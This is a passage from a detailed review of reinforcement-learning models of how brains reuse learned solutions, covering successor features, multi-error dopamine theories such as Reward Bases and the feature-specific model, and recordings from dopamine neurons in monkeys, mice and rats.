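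On test trials, the visual signal was already present when the four cities came on screen. Since fMRI signals lag behind brain activity, people must have started to recall the trained cities when they saw the prices. The signal also remained when the researchers excluded trials on which the person then chose the city it represented. People with a stronger signal for the better trained city reused it more often, with a rank correlation of 0.45. The signal in the prefrontal cortex vanished after the same exclusion and didn't predict reuse, so it may reflect the choice itself.

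The researchers also looked in the brain images for the gem counts of the trained cities, which people would need to calculate profits. They expected to find them in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, or in the orbitofrontal cortex, but found them in neither. The classifier may have missed them because it had learned to recognize the numbers in a different task. Each set of prices also came up five times per block, so people may have worked out the best city the first time and then remembered the answer. The images are therefore evidence that people recall old solutions, but not that they compute the product ψ·w to choose between them.

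### What the gem game cannot separate

Each trial was a single choice with no later steps, so a city's successor features were just its gem counts. The game therefore can't show whether people store long-run totals.

The game doesn't test GPI in its usual form either. If GPI scored all four cities, as it scored every door in the three-room building, it would make the same choices as the planner. The prediction that people will choose City 4 at prices of (−1, 1, 1) comes from an extra assumption, that people consider only the solutions that were best in training. That is closer to Mehta and colleagues' method of picking one stored policy than to GPI, which chooses again at every step. The results are evidence about which options people consider, but they give little evidence about whether people can combine parts of old solutions.

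Poor memory could produce the same choices, because a planner who remembered only Cities 1 and 4 well would appear to reuse old solutions. After the scan, people estimated the gem counts from the last block. As this explanation predicts, those with less accurate estimates for Cities 2 and 3 had reused trained solutions more often (rank correlation 0.49). But on average, people didn't remember the trained cities' counts reliably better than the others.

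Another possibility is that people neglected the third gem, whose price was zero in all four training tasks. A planner who ignored it during the test would choose City 1, City 4, City 1 and City 3, in the order of the table. The first three choices match the reuse strategy. The fourth matches the full planner's choice, at the prices where people were evenly split. People probably didn't ignore the third gem completely, since the feedback screen listed it and the test prices made it matter. But a vague memory of its counts would push their choices in the same direction.

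Hall-McMaster and colleagues also discuss the possibility that people learn to make similar choices when prices are similar, as a neural network that takes the prices as input would. This fits the choices, including the even split, but not the brain images, which showed much stronger signals for the trained cities than for the best one. People may also have had little reason to consider all four cities, because the best one earned only 10 to 20 points more than the better of the trained ones.

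### Evidence that people also plan

In a different game, planning explained most people's choices. Ludwig, Siegel and Schulz (2025), in *Multi-task Learning in the Human Brain*, asked 42 people to collect fruit for animals in a small branching market. Schulz also worked on the 2021 experiment. People knew beforehand which fruits each animal liked, but had to discover where the fruits were. After six trials with one to three animals, they had three trials with new animals, and then the fruits moved.

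On the trials with new animals, a planner that remembered the fruits' positions best fitted 24 people, and an equal mixture of planning and stored values best fitted the other 18. People also did better with new animals when they had practised with more animals in the same block. Ludwig and colleagues didn't include successor features with GPI among their models, so their results don't show whether it would have fitted better. Six trials, compared with 32 in the gem game, may also be too few for people to settle on solutions worth reusing.

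People may also plan ahead and store the results. Carvalho, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2025), in *Preemptive Solving of Future Problems*, propose that someone who passes a grocery shop while looking for coffee imagines fetching groceries and remembers the solution for later. They tested this in grid mazes with 100 people per experiment. Participants learned routes to some objects, then had to reach another object near the end of a familiar route but not on it. They usually succeeded, and partly reused an old route about 62 percent of the time. A model based on successor features almost never reached the new object, because its predictions covered only the places on its training routes.

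In a second maze, a new shortcut cut the best route from 61 steps to 55, but people still partly reused an old route 63 percent of the time. The researchers' own model did so 99.5 percent of the time and a standard planning algorithm 39 percent, so people's flexibility fell between the two. Response times provide some further evidence that people planned in advance. People started moving about 6 percent sooner from a familiar place 56 steps from the goal than from an unfamiliar place 44 steps away, although planning on the spot should have taken longer for the longer route.

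Stored predictions may also help people learn how a place is organized, even if people don't use them directly to choose actions. In *The successor representation subserves hierarchical abstraction for goal-directed behavior*, Wientjes and Holroyd (2024) had 120 people guide visitors to paintings in a virtual museum with 15 rooms. The rooms were grouped into three wings, but participants weren't told this. A successor representation best predicted how quickly people responded in each room, but a simpler model based only on which wing each room was in best predicted where they went. People whose response times reflected the wings more strongly also earned more and were better at reconstructing the museum from memory. These are correlations, so they don't show that the stored predictions caused the better performance.

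### Exploring a maze before it holds a reward

Many of these ideas go back to *latent learning*, in which an animal that has explored a maze without any reward later learns faster than one that hasn't. The benefit depends on how it explored. In an older rat experiment that Menezes and colleagues set out to explain, some rats explored until they reached the empty spot where food would later appear. Others explored for as long, but the experimenters removed them from wherever they were. Once the food arrived, the first group learned fastest, and the second still learned faster than rats that hadn't explored.

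Menezes and colleagues simulated this with neural networks that learned successor features. In a 10 × 10 grid and a maze modelled on Tolman's, the agents explored for 50 trials without reward, then had 50 trials with a reward at the goal. Like the rats, the agents benefited from exploration that led to the future goal. Exploration that ended at a wrong location helped less. If exploration keeps ending at the goal, the agent predicts many visits there, so a new reward at the goal immediately raises the values of the states that lead to it. One-way doors that stopped agents from turning back also helped, particularly when agents had a limited number of steps.

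Part of the advantage may come from a choice in the simulation. Real rats were briefly shut in the goal box after reaching it, so in trials that ended at a set location, the researchers made the agent repeatedly replay staying there. This adds predicted visits to the goal beyond those from the agent's own exploration.

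## Models in which dopamine carries many prediction errors

The delivery robot needed one prediction error for speed and another for energy. If animals store successor features, their brains must also produce many errors at once. For about two decades, the leading theory of how the brain learns from reward assumed that dopamine, a chemical messenger, carried a single error. In newer models, dopamine carries many errors, but only some of these models would let an animal change its priorities without relearning.

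### The classic account

A small number of cells in the midbrain release dopamine over large areas of the brain, including the striatum, a deep structure that helps select actions. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that the activity of many of these cells in monkeys closely followed the TD error. According to The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward*, a light came on before the monkey received a bit of apple or juice. At first the cells fired faster only when the juice arrived. After training, they fired faster when the light came on, and their firing dipped if no juice followed.

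If the juice is worth 10 and there is no discounting, the TD errors are:

| Event | Reward | Next prediction | Previous prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice, before training | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Light, after training | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Juice, after training | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| No juice, after training | 0 | 0 | 10 | −10 |

In the theory, the cortex supplies a description of the situation, the striatum turns it into a predicted value, and dopamine adjusts the connections between the cortex and striatum. A burst of dopamine raises the prediction and a dip lowers it. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) found that the brain's wiring computes part of the TD error. When the researchers stimulated cells in the striatum, the dopamine cells' response matched γV(now) − V(a moment ago), which is the TD error without the reward.

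The theory also explains *blocking*. A rat that already knows that a tone predicts food learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone, because the food no longer causes a prediction error. Rats did learn about the added cue when researchers artificially activated their dopamine cells (described in Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026, *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*).

There were two reasons to expect dopamine to carry a single prediction error. An animal choosing between food and water has to compare them on one scale. Also, the branches of one dopamine cell spread over about 2.7 percent of the striatum on its side of the brain, so the cell can hardly send a signal to only a few others.

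Even in 1997, only 55 to 80 percent of the recorded cells followed the pattern. Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*, call the original theory "probably too simple". Some researchers want to replace it. Vijay Namboodiri, a neuroscientist quoted by The Transmitter, proposes that dopamine marks an event as meaningful and prompts the animal to look back for its cause.

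A single prediction error has the same drawback as a single Q-value when priorities change, because it trains one total value in which food and water are already added together. A rat that found a stream while hungry would have to drink there again when thirsty before the stream's value rose.

### An error for every stimulus

Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observed in *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex* that dopamine cells in rats also fire faster when an expected reward changes flavour. If the two flavours are equally good, the classic error is zero. The 2018 *sensory prediction error* model accounts for such responses by giving every stimulus its own error.

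Let fⱼ(s) be 1 if stimulus j is present in state s and 0 otherwise. The animal learns M(s, j), the expected discounted total of stimulus j from state s onwards, using the error

δⱼ = fⱼ(s) + γM(s′, j) − M(s, j)

This is the successor representation, with stimuli in place of locations. The animal also learns a number U(j) for how rewarding each stimulus is, and the value of a state is

V(s) = Σ M(s, j) U(j), summed over all stimuli j

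This has the same form as ψ·w, with stimuli as the reward features and U as the weights. Reward can also be one of the features. If fⱼ is the reward, M(s, j) is the ordinary value of the state and δⱼ is the classic reward prediction error, so the model contains the classic theory as one component.

Suppose a rat expects a drop of cherry juice and gets grape juice that it likes equally well. The reward error is zero, but the error for grape is 1 − 0 = 1 and the error for cherry is 0 − 1 = −1. The rat learns to expect grape from these flavor errors, which it wouldn't learn from the reward error alone.

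To compare the model with recordings, its designers added up all the errors and treated the sum as the dopamine signal. They didn't know which cells respond to which stimuli, so they assumed that each cell was equally likely to carry any of the errors. They described this as provisional, and it can hide a response. In the juice example, the plain sum is zero. It becomes 0.75 if negative errors count for only a quarter of their size, as they do when the model updates its predictions. (The reason for this is that dopamine cells have much less room to slow down than to speed up.)

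The sum also can't correctly update the individual predictions. If every prediction received the total of 0.75, the rat would learn to expect more cherry as well as more grape. The model therefore requires each prediction to receive its own error, even if a recording shows only the total.

With these errors, an animal can learn that one neutral stimulus leads to another. If a light always follows a tone, the light causes an error at first, and the tone comes to predict it. With γ = 0.9, M(tone, light) settles at 0.9. If the animal later learns that the light is worth 10, the tone is immediately worth 9, although no reward has ever followed it. The classic model learns nothing from these pairings until a reward is involved.

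The order of learning can cause mistakes, as it did for the delivery robot after the landslide. Suppose the rat learns that the tone leads to the light, and only afterwards that the light leads to food. Its list of predictions for the tone then includes the light but not the food. If the food later makes the rat ill, the model lowers the value of the light but not the tone. Rats in an experiment of this kind, however, did respond less to the earlier cue. The model can reproduce this result if the rat mentally replays the light while learning that the food is bad. In that case, the effect should be weaker when the rat has less time for replay before the test.

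The model predicts that a cell tracking a stimulus responds to it as classic dopamine cells respond to reward. The cell should fire faster when the stimulus is unexpected, respond to the earliest cue that predicts it, and slow down when it fails to appear. These responses might be visible only in the pattern across many cells, since one cell may carry several errors.

### An error for every kind of reward

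Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, keep a much shorter list, with one entry for each kind of reward, such as food or water. If rᵢ is the amount of reward i and mᵢ is the animal's present need for it, then

r = m₁r₁ + m₂r₂ + …

The animal learns a separate value for each kind of reward from a separate error, and combines the values using its present needs:

δᵢ = rᵢ + γVᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)

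V(s) = m₁V₁(s) + m₂V₂(s) + …

These are successor features under other names. The amounts rᵢ are the reward features φ, the needs mᵢ are the reward weights w, and the values Vᵢ are the entries of ψ for a state. Millidge and colleagues note that the method also works for action values, in which case the last line becomes Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a)·w. If a path leads to 10 units of food and 2 of water, a hungry rat with needs (1, 0) values it at 10. After a meal its needs might be (0, 1), and it immediately values the path at 2.

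An older multi-objective model also learns a value for each kind of reward, but multiplies each reward by the need while the animal is learning:

δᵢ = mᵢrᵢ + γVᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s), with V(s) = V₁(s) + V₂(s) + …

The two models behave identically while the rat's needs stay the same. In the older model, a hungry rat stores 10 for food and 0 for water. After the rat eats, the path's total stays at 10 until the rat walks the path again and corrects both numbers. Reweighting therefore requires both separate errors and stored values that don't depend on the rat's needs.

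Reward Bases saves memory by keeping only a short list of reward types. In a simulated room of 36 squares with three kinds of object, it stored 108 numbers, while the successor representation stored 1,296. The two did about equally well when the valuable object changed, and both beat ordinary TD learning. The drawback is that the animal needs the right list in advance, because it can't estimate the value of a reward outside the list. Millidge and colleagues suggest that evolution fixed much of the list, including nutrients, water and salt, and that the brain might learn further entries.

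They also suggest where the weights could come from. Each weight could be proportional to the body's ideal level of something minus its present level. If the ideal salt level is 10, a present level of 12 gives a weight of −2 and a level of 6 gives a weight of 4. The rat could then value salt correctly the first time it runs short of salt.

### Re-scoring without a better plan

When an animal's needs change, the model of Millidge and colleagues instantly gives the exact values of the animal's current policy under the new reward. Millidge and colleagues call these values optimal, but their derivation uses the transitions under the current policy, and a different policy may do better.

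Suppose a hungry rat has always gone to a clearing to eat berries and has never visited the stream there. Its stored water total for the clearing is zero, like the robot's count of visits to the warehouse. When the rat gets thirsty, it therefore goes to a small puddle instead of the clearing.

GPI would send the rat to the clearing if it also had the totals for a policy that goes to the stream. But Reward Bases keeps only one value per kind of reward and has no step that compares policies.

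In the simulated room, agents with Reward Bases still needed some retraining each time the valuable object changed. Millidge and colleagues attribute this to imprecise values after limited experience. The values' dependence on the old policy could also have contributed, since the agents had been heading for a different object when they learned them.

### Needs that affect learning, and cells that mix errors

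In the basic model, a rat that isn't thirsty learns about water as quickly as a thirsty one. Animals seem to learn less about rewards they don't currently need, so Millidge and colleagues also describe a version in which the need scales the dopamine signal:

dopamine error = mᵢδᵢ

change in Vᵢ = α × mᵢ² × δᵢ

where α is the learning rate. With a need of 0.5, the rat learns a quarter as fast as with a need of 1. A negative need doesn't stop learning, because its square is positive, so a rat that dislikes salt still learns where the salt is. But a rat with no thirst at all learns nothing about a stream it passes, and has no water value to re-score later. This version makes dopamine responses change as soon as the need does, at the price of some flexibility.

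The simplest arrangement would be a separate group of dopamine cells for each reward. Millidge and colleagues show that cells carrying mixtures of the errors can also work. Suppose one cell carries 0.8 of the food error and 0.2 of the water error, and another carries 0.3 and 0.7. If the food error is 1 and the water error is −1, the cells signal 0.6 and −0.4. Only that pair of errors produces these two signals, so both errors can be recovered. If both cells had the same mixture, the two errors could not be separated.

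The brain wouldn't have to solve these equations explicitly. In a simulated network with 10 dopamine cells and 50 striatal cells, random fixed connections carried the mixed errors to the striatum. The connections from the striatum back to the dopamine cells gradually adapted to the random ones, a process called *feedback alignment*. After training, the striatum's output was close to the correct value of each stimulus, and dropped to almost zero when the animal didn't need that reward. The simulation assumed that the slow background level of dopamine carries information about needs while brief changes carry the errors.

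If separate groups of dopamine cells carry the errors for food and water, a food cell should ignore errors in the amount of water. If each cell carries a mixture, most cells should respond to both kinds of error, to different degrees. Millidge and colleagues found the second pattern in a small set of monkey recordings.

### An error for every part of the situation

The *feature-specific* model, published in 2024, also gives dopamine cells different errors, but all of them concern the same total reward. Nathaniel Daw, a computational neuroscientist at Princeton, helped develop it after recordings from mice in a virtual maze did not fit the classic theory. The cells responded to many things as the mice moved through the maze, but fairly uniformly to the reward. According to The Transmitter, the model starts from the fact that no dopamine cell receives input from the whole brain.

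Let xᵢ(s) describe one part of the animal's situation, such as whether a light is on. These are features of the state, not reward features. The animal learns how much each one adds to the expected reward, cᵢ, and predicts

V(s) = c₁x₁(s) + c₂x₂(s) + …

Each channel handles one term of this sum. With N channels, the error in channel i is

δᵢ = r/N + γcᵢxᵢ(s′) − cᵢxᵢ(s)

Adding up all the channels gives r + γV(s′) − V(s), the classic error. If dopamine from different cells mixes thoroughly in the striatum, the animal learns exactly as the classic theory predicts, even though the individual cells behave differently.

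For example, suppose a light and a tone come on together before a reward of 10, with no discounting, and the animal has learned to credit 6 points to the light and 4 to the tone. When both come on, the channels signal 6 and 4, for a total of 10. When the reward arrives and both go off, each channel gets half the reward, so the light channel signals 5 − 6 = −1 and the tone channel signals 5 − 4 = 1. The total is zero, as it should be for a predicted reward, but a researcher recording from one cell would see a dip or a burst.

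In the model's simulation of the maze, a neural network learned to count towers on the left and right of a corridor and turn to the side with more. After about 130,000 trials it chose correctly at least 80 percent of the time. The network described each moment with 64 numbers, one for each channel. The channels' errors varied with position, viewing angle, the side on which a tower appeared, and the wallpaper pattern, which repeated every 43 centimetres and was unrelated to the reward. At the end of the maze, nearly all channels responded to the reward, because each received the same share of it.

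In the model, a tower on the side that is already ahead should cause a larger response than a tower on the side that is behind, because it makes a correct choice more likely. The responses to towers are therefore not plain sensory signals. The model also predicts that expectation reduces the response to reward in some cells more than in others. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* (2024) derives the further prediction that dopamine cells should respond to the same features as the part of the striatum that supplies their input.

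### Why these channels can't be reweighted

The feature-specific model splits predicted reward according to which part of the situation predicts it, whereas successor features split it according to what the animal will get. The feature-specific model's parts add up to the correct total, but they aren't enough to work out how that total would change if one outcome became less valuable.

If a light comes on before 10 units of food in one cage and before 10 units of water in another, an animal that is equally hungry and thirsty gets a total reward of 10 in each. The channels receive the same state features and reward in both cages, so they learn the same numbers, and the light is worth 10 in both.

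The animal now drinks until it is no longer thirsty. The light should still be worth 10 in the first cage and nothing in the second, but the stored numbers are the same for both. Reducing the weight of the light channel would correct the value in the second cage but make it wrong in the first. Adding a state feature for the taste of water wouldn't solve this, because it would help the animal recognize water on arrival but the light channel would still hold only a total.

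In a variant of the model, the channels stay separate all the way back to the striatum. A sound and a light that used different channels would then no longer block each other. Each channel would still learn from the total reward, so the variant doesn't allow reweighting either.

### Comparing the models

| Model | What the components stand for | Reward signal in each | Do new weights change behaviour at once? | Response to a cue | Response to the outcome |
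|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | One total | Total reward | No | All cells follow the cue's total value | All cells follow the difference from the expected total |
| Sensory errors | Stimuli, possibly including reward | Presence of that stimulus | Yes, by re-scoring known behaviour | Cells respond if the cue is unexpected or predicts their stimulus | Burst for an unexpected stimulus, dip for a missing one |
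| Reward Bases | Kinds of reward | Amount of that reward | Yes, by re-scoring known behaviour | Cells respond most to cues for their kinds of reward | Cells respond to errors in the amount of their kinds of reward |
| Feature-specific | Parts of the situation | Equal share of total reward | No | Cells respond to different parts of the situation | Nearly all respond to reward, with varying effects of expectation |

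Experimenters could distinguish the models by replacing an expected reward with a different one of equal value, such as banana instead of juice. The classic model predicts no response. The sensory-error model and Reward Bases both predict a burst in banana cells and a dip in juice cells. The feature-specific model predicts the same response as to the expected juice, except in any channels that respond to the sight or smell of banana.

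Swapping one worthless stimulus for another, such as a red light for a green one, would help distinguish sensory errors from Reward Bases, because only sensory errors predict a response if the lights aren't linked to a reward. Changing the animal's needs is another test. If an animal drinks its fill of juice, the version of Reward Bases with scaled errors predicts a weaker response to the juice cue on the next trial, before the animal tastes juice again. In the classic and feature-specific models, the response changes only after new experience, unless the animal's description of its situation already includes thirst.

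Such tests matter because models with many prediction errors are easy to fit to almost any recording. Namboodiri worries that researchers can always find some input that makes a prediction-error model match their data. This objection applies especially to the feature-specific model, which doesn't specify the features. Joshua Dudman, another critic in The Transmitter's article, says the model matches the mouse data only qualitatively. Reward Bases is easier to refute because an experimenter can control the amounts of food and water and the animal's need for each.

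### Other errors that dopamine might carry

*Correctness is its own reward* (2025), which models how zebra finches learn to sing, lists further theories of why dopamine cells respond differently from one another. *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2020) proposed one of them, in which the cells represent how reward varies as well as its average, and some cells are more optimistic than others. Suppose a cue leads to a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability. A learner that weights positive and negative errors equally settles on a prediction of 5. One that weights positive errors four times as heavily as negative ones settles on 8, where the weighted positive error, 4 × (10 − 8) = 8, balances the negative error of 8 when no reward comes.

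An animal with a range of such predictions can tell a gamble from a guaranteed reward of 5. This could help it become more cautious without relearning, but it wouldn't help the animal respond to thirst, because the predictions don't distinguish water from food. Millidge and colleagues point out that the two ideas are compatible, since an animal could learn a range of predictions for each kind of reward.

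Dopamine may also carry errors for different time scales. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* (2024) describes regions of the rat striatum that discount future rewards at different rates. A reward of 10 that is two steps away is worth 8.1 with γ = 0.9 and 2.5 with γ = 0.5. The ratio of the two values shows how far away the reward is, which neither value shows alone. An animal that kept both values could use this information if it suddenly needed to eat soon.

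In Sousa's (2024) model, time-magnitude reinforcement learning, the animal learns how likely each size of reward is at each delay. The Champalimaud Foundation (2025), where Sousa worked on the idea with Joe Paton, describes it as a proposal that different cells respond to different combinations of size and delay. An animal that learned this way could change its preferences about risk and delay, but it would also need to track the kind of reward to change its preference between food and water.

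Other errors may teach an animal how to move. Wärnberg and Kumar (2023), in *Feasibility of dopamine as a vector-valued feedback signal in the basal ganglia*, consider a mouse that reaches for a food pellet. Its paw can miss to the side, in height or in depth, and one number for the total distance doesn't tell it which to correct. Their model has an error for each dimension of the movement:

error in dimension k = actual output − target output

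(The full rule also multiplies this by how strongly the output responds to a change in its input.)

A simulated striatum was trained for 5,000 trials to produce a four-dimensional pattern. It learned much better with four errors than with one. Sending the same signal to every striatal cell worked no better than leaving the connections into and within the striatum unchanged.

The simulation also addresses the objection that dopamine spreads too widely to carry separate errors. Each striatal cell received a different random mixture of the four errors from nearby release sites, and feedback alignment made the mixtures usable, as in the simulated network for Reward Bases. This worked only if dopamine spread over an intermediate distance, because with too little spread hardly any reached the cells, and with too much they all received the same total. Learning was also worse when dopamine acted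 more slowly than the movement changed, although fast chemical processes at the connections could compensate. The model assumes that the midbrain already has the separate errors and doesn't explain how it would compute them.

A prediction error can also leave out part of the prediction. *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* (2025) models dopamine in one part of the striatum as the reward minus the prediction based on the visual stimulus alone. Suppose a mouse expects 3 points because of the stimulus and another 5 for other reasons, and receives 10. The classic error is 2, but this model's error is 7. Like the feature-specific model, it bases each error on part of the animal's information, but it uses the whole reward instead of a share. Neither model's errors separate food from water, so neither would let a thirsty animal re-score what it learned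 while hungry.

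## Recordings from dopamine neurons and tests in animals

Models of dopamine differ on which prediction errors a cell carries. To test them, researchers change something specific, such as the flavour of a reward or an animal's thirst, and watch which cells respond. Electrodes record the spikes of single cells. In calcium imaging, a protein glows inside active cells, so researchers can follow many cells at once. Other sensors glow when dopamine reaches them. These measure how much dopamine arrives at a spot but not which cells released it, so they can't distinguish one shared error from several that add up.

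### Do cells specialize in one kind of reward?

Reward Bases, the model with one value per kind of reward, predicts that some dopamine cells respond more to prediction errors about food and others more to prediction errors about drink. Millidge and colleagues looked for data to test this and found one suitable published experiment, by Armin Lak and others, in which a single monkey worked for both juice and banana.

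The monkey saw five pictures, each standing for a certain amount of juice or banana. The researchers first had it choose between pairs of pictures to measure how much it valued each reward. They then showed one picture at a time and delivered the reward 1.5 seconds later, while recording 19 dopamine cells. The monkey's two favourite rewards were the largest amount of juice and the largest amount of banana.

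If every cell carried the same error, cells that responded strongly to one favourite reward should also have responded strongly to the other, but the correlation between the two responses was about zero. To estimate the correlation expected if the cells didn't distinguish the two rewards, Millidge and colleagues shuffled the trials 1,000 times, and every shuffle gave a higher correlation than the real data. One cell's firing rate closely tracked the amount of juice but dropped below its resting level when the picture signalled the most banana.

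In seven of the 19 cells, the response to value depended on the type of reward. Chance alone would produce about one such cell. But all 19 cells responded more to more valuable rewards, and most seemed to mix the two errors in different proportions. This fits the version of Reward Bases with mixtures better than the version with separate groups of cells.

The evidence is thin because it comes from one monkey and the responses were to the pictures, not the rewards. In the feature-specific model, different cells respond to different parts of the situation, so they could respond differently to the pictures while carrying errors about the same total reward. Millidge and colleagues tested a model in which each cell had its own response to each picture, and it explained the data less economically than value and reward type did. This makes a purely visual explanation less likely, but only recordings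 at the moment of an unexpected reward would test it directly. The sensory-error model could also explain the results, since banana and juice differ in taste and texture.

In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025) played mice one tone when food was available at one port and another tone when water was available at a second port. After a night without food, the mice completed 68 percent of the food trials and 29 percent of the water trials. After a night without water, the preference reversed.

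Calcium imaging showed the same shift in dopamine cells. The table gives the average peak response in z-scores, which measure a signal in multiples of its normal variation.

| Need | Cells recorded | Response to food tone | Response to water tone | Cells responding to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 84 | 1.48 | 0.51 | 72 percent |
| Thirsty | 69 | 0.62 | 2.02 | 62 percent |

Most cells therefore responded to both tones, and the animal's need changed the size of each response. Cells that responded strongly to one tone also tended to respond strongly to the other (correlation about 0.5). The researchers then activated AgRP neurons, cells in the hypothalamus that drive hunger, in mice that had eaten and drunk freely. The average response to the food tone rose from 2.40 to 6.05, while the response to the water tone didn't change reliably.

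These results are evidence against separate groups of cells for food and water. They also suggest that hunger acts on the signals coming into the dopamine cells. If hunger simply made the cells more excitable, their response to the water tone would have risen too.

The mouse results don't rule out mixtures. A cell with a generally brighter signal would respond more to both tones, which would produce a correlation even among cells that prefer food or water to different degrees. The best check would be whether hunger boosts some cells more than others, but Mamaligas and colleagues couldn't reliably identify the same cell on a hungry day and a thirsty day. A single error also fits the results if it comes from a total value that already accounts for hunger.

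Dopamine cells may specialize more at other moments or in other animals. Mamaligas and colleagues cite earlier work in which largely separate groups of dopamine cells responded to food and to water after the animal swallowed them. According to Millidge and colleagues, different dopamine cells in insects respond to sugar, water, courtship and unpleasant stimuli.

### Varied responses along the way, similar responses at the reward

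The feature-specific model grew out of calcium recordings of 303 dopamine cells from 20 mice, which earned water by turning towards whichever side of a virtual maze had more towers. During the run, different cells responded to different things, such as the towers on one side, but most responded similarly when the water arrived.

The model's designers argue that this pattern counts against models in which each cell predicts a different outcome. In those models, a cell that responds to towers because it predicts towers and a cell that responds to a place because it predicts reaching it should also respond differently when the water arrives. In the designers' model, both cells respond to the water in the same way.

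The recordings also confirmed the model's prediction about towers. Cells that responded to towers did so much more strongly when the new tower was on the side that had already shown more. This is hard to explain as a purely sensory prediction error, which should be smaller when the tower is expected. The correct side had about six towers on average and the other side about one, so a mouse that has seen more towers on the left should expect the next one there too.

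The reward responses also differed in the way the model predicts. On average, the cells responded more to water after a difficult trial, when the mouse had less reason to expect it. The size and direction of this effect varied from cell to cell.

However, the mice worked only for water, so their cells' similar responses to it don't show whether the same cells would respond alike to food. Reward Bases can't explain the varied responses during the run, because with one kind of reward it has only one value to predict. The maze results show that the description of the situation shapes the cells' errors, but not whether the cells also divide the reward by kind.

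### Errors about events that carry no value

Changing a reward's flavour can test whether dopamine signals more than value, because the animal still gets a reward it likes. In 2017 Chang and colleagues first taught rats that a cue predicted food of a certain flavour, then added a second cue and changed the flavour. Rats normally learn about the second cue because the flavour is unexpected. They learned much less when the researchers used light to silence their dopamine neurons (optogenetics) at the moment of the change.

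This leaves open how the rest of the brain could tell which flavour was unexpected. Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues (2019), in *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors*, recorded 30 probable dopamine cells in seven rats that drank grape or tropical punch Kool-Aid, which they liked equally. Single cells fired faster when the flavour changed, but by about the same amount whether it changed from grape to tropical punch or the reverse. An individual cell's firing therefore indicated that something unexpected had happened, but not which flavour had appeared.

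The researchers then trained a classifier on the pattern across all 30 cells. It could identify the flavour only for drops whose flavour had changed, and only during roughly the first ten trials after the change. Once the rats expected the new flavour, the classifier did no better than chance. The cells therefore carried information about the error rather than the flavour itself. Stalnaker and colleagues found a similar pattern in scans of the human midbrain.

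For successor features, the separate errors must be recoverable from the cells' combined activity, as in the example where two cells carried different mixtures of the food and water errors. The classifier shows that some of this information is present, but not that the striatum uses it or that the brain could recover separate errors for many features from the same cells.

Sharpe and colleagues, also in 2017, ran a harder test, using events with no reward at all. They used *sensory preconditioning*, in which an animal first learns that one neutral cue leads to another. Rats learned that cue A led to cue X. The researchers then presented A together with a new cue, C, followed again by X. Rats normally learn little about C, because A already predicts X. But when the researchers briefly activated dopamine cells as X appeared, the rats did learn that C led to X. After X had been paired with food,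 they checked the food cup in response to C.

Activating the cells two or three minutes after X had no such effect. In a second experiment, the researchers silenced the cells as one neutral cue ended and another began, and the rats learned less about that pair. Brief dopamine signals can therefore cause an animal to learn a connection between two neutral events, and the animal needs these signals to learn it normally.

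### The devaluation test that the successor model fails

The sensory-error model, which stores a successor representation of stimuli, explains what Sharpe's rats learned. It doesn't explain why they responded less to C after the food lost its value. The researchers had devalued the food by making the rats ill after they ate it, away from the training chamber and without any of the cues.

The model gets this case wrong because of the order of learning. C last appeared before X was linked to food, so making the food unpleasant does not change the model's value for C.

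The first attempt to fix this was to let the artificial activation strengthen C's predictions of every stimulus, including food. But simulated rats would then have gone to the food cup in response to all the cues during early training, and real rats didn't. Adding mental replay of X gave the right result. If the effect turns out not to depend on the time available for replay, a planner, which needs no replay, is a better explanation.

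In another experiment, researchers activated dopamine cells when an expected food reward arrived, and the rats learned that a new cue predicted that food. The rats also responded less to the cue once the food lost its value. The successor model accounts for this result because its predictions for the cue include the food from the start.

### Neutral cues and repeated actions

The experiments with artificial activation show that dopamine can make an animal learn about neutral events, but not that it normally signals errors in predicting them. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, measured natural dopamine release in two parts of the striatum while 14 rats heard neutral sounds in pairs, A then B and C then D. At first, every sound caused a release. The responses to all four shrank with repetition, but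 those to B and D, which the rats could predict, shrank faster.

Fading novelty could explain the general decline, but not the difference between predicted and unpredicted sounds. In a second group of five rats, the researchers reversed the order of each pair. The responses to B and D returned immediately, now that nothing predicted them. In a third group of six rats, they changed the pairs so that A led to D and C led to B. B and D still followed another sound, but the dopamine response to them rose again, one to three seconds after the sound began. The rats had therefore learned which sound to expect.

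Dopamine release in both parts of the striatum also showed the usual errors about food later in the experiment. This makes it harder to assign errors about neutral stimuli to one set of dopamine cells and reward errors to another. But the sensors recorded total dopamine release, so the study can't show whether individual cells carry separate errors.

Costa and colleagues considered whether the rats might value new sounds for their own sake or expect any sound to lead to food. They argue that in either case the responses to A and C should have grown with training, as responses to a food cue do, but they shrank. An explanation based on how noticeable an event is fits the results better, because unexpected sounds are more noticeable, but it still requires the brain to predict which sound comes next.

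In the final test, after the researchers had paired B with food, the rats searched the food cup more in response to A than to C, so they had connected A with the food through B. But their dopamine release didn't differ between A and C. When the researchers inactivated part of the orbitofrontal cortex, a region involved in inferring outcomes, the rats no longer searched more in response to A than to C, and dopamine release in response to A fell. An earlier study of single dopamine cells had found more firing for A than for C, so the result may depend on how dopamine activity is measured.

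Some dopamine errors concern the animal's own actions. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to turn left or right depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly low or mostly high. In the tail (rear) of the striatum, dopamine rose when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site. The researchers compared this signal with an *action prediction error*, which is the action taken (counted as 1) minus how strongly the animal's habits predicted it. If the mouse turns left after low tones four times out of five, the error for turning left is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. After an unfamiliar noise, when left and right are equally likely, the error is 0.5.

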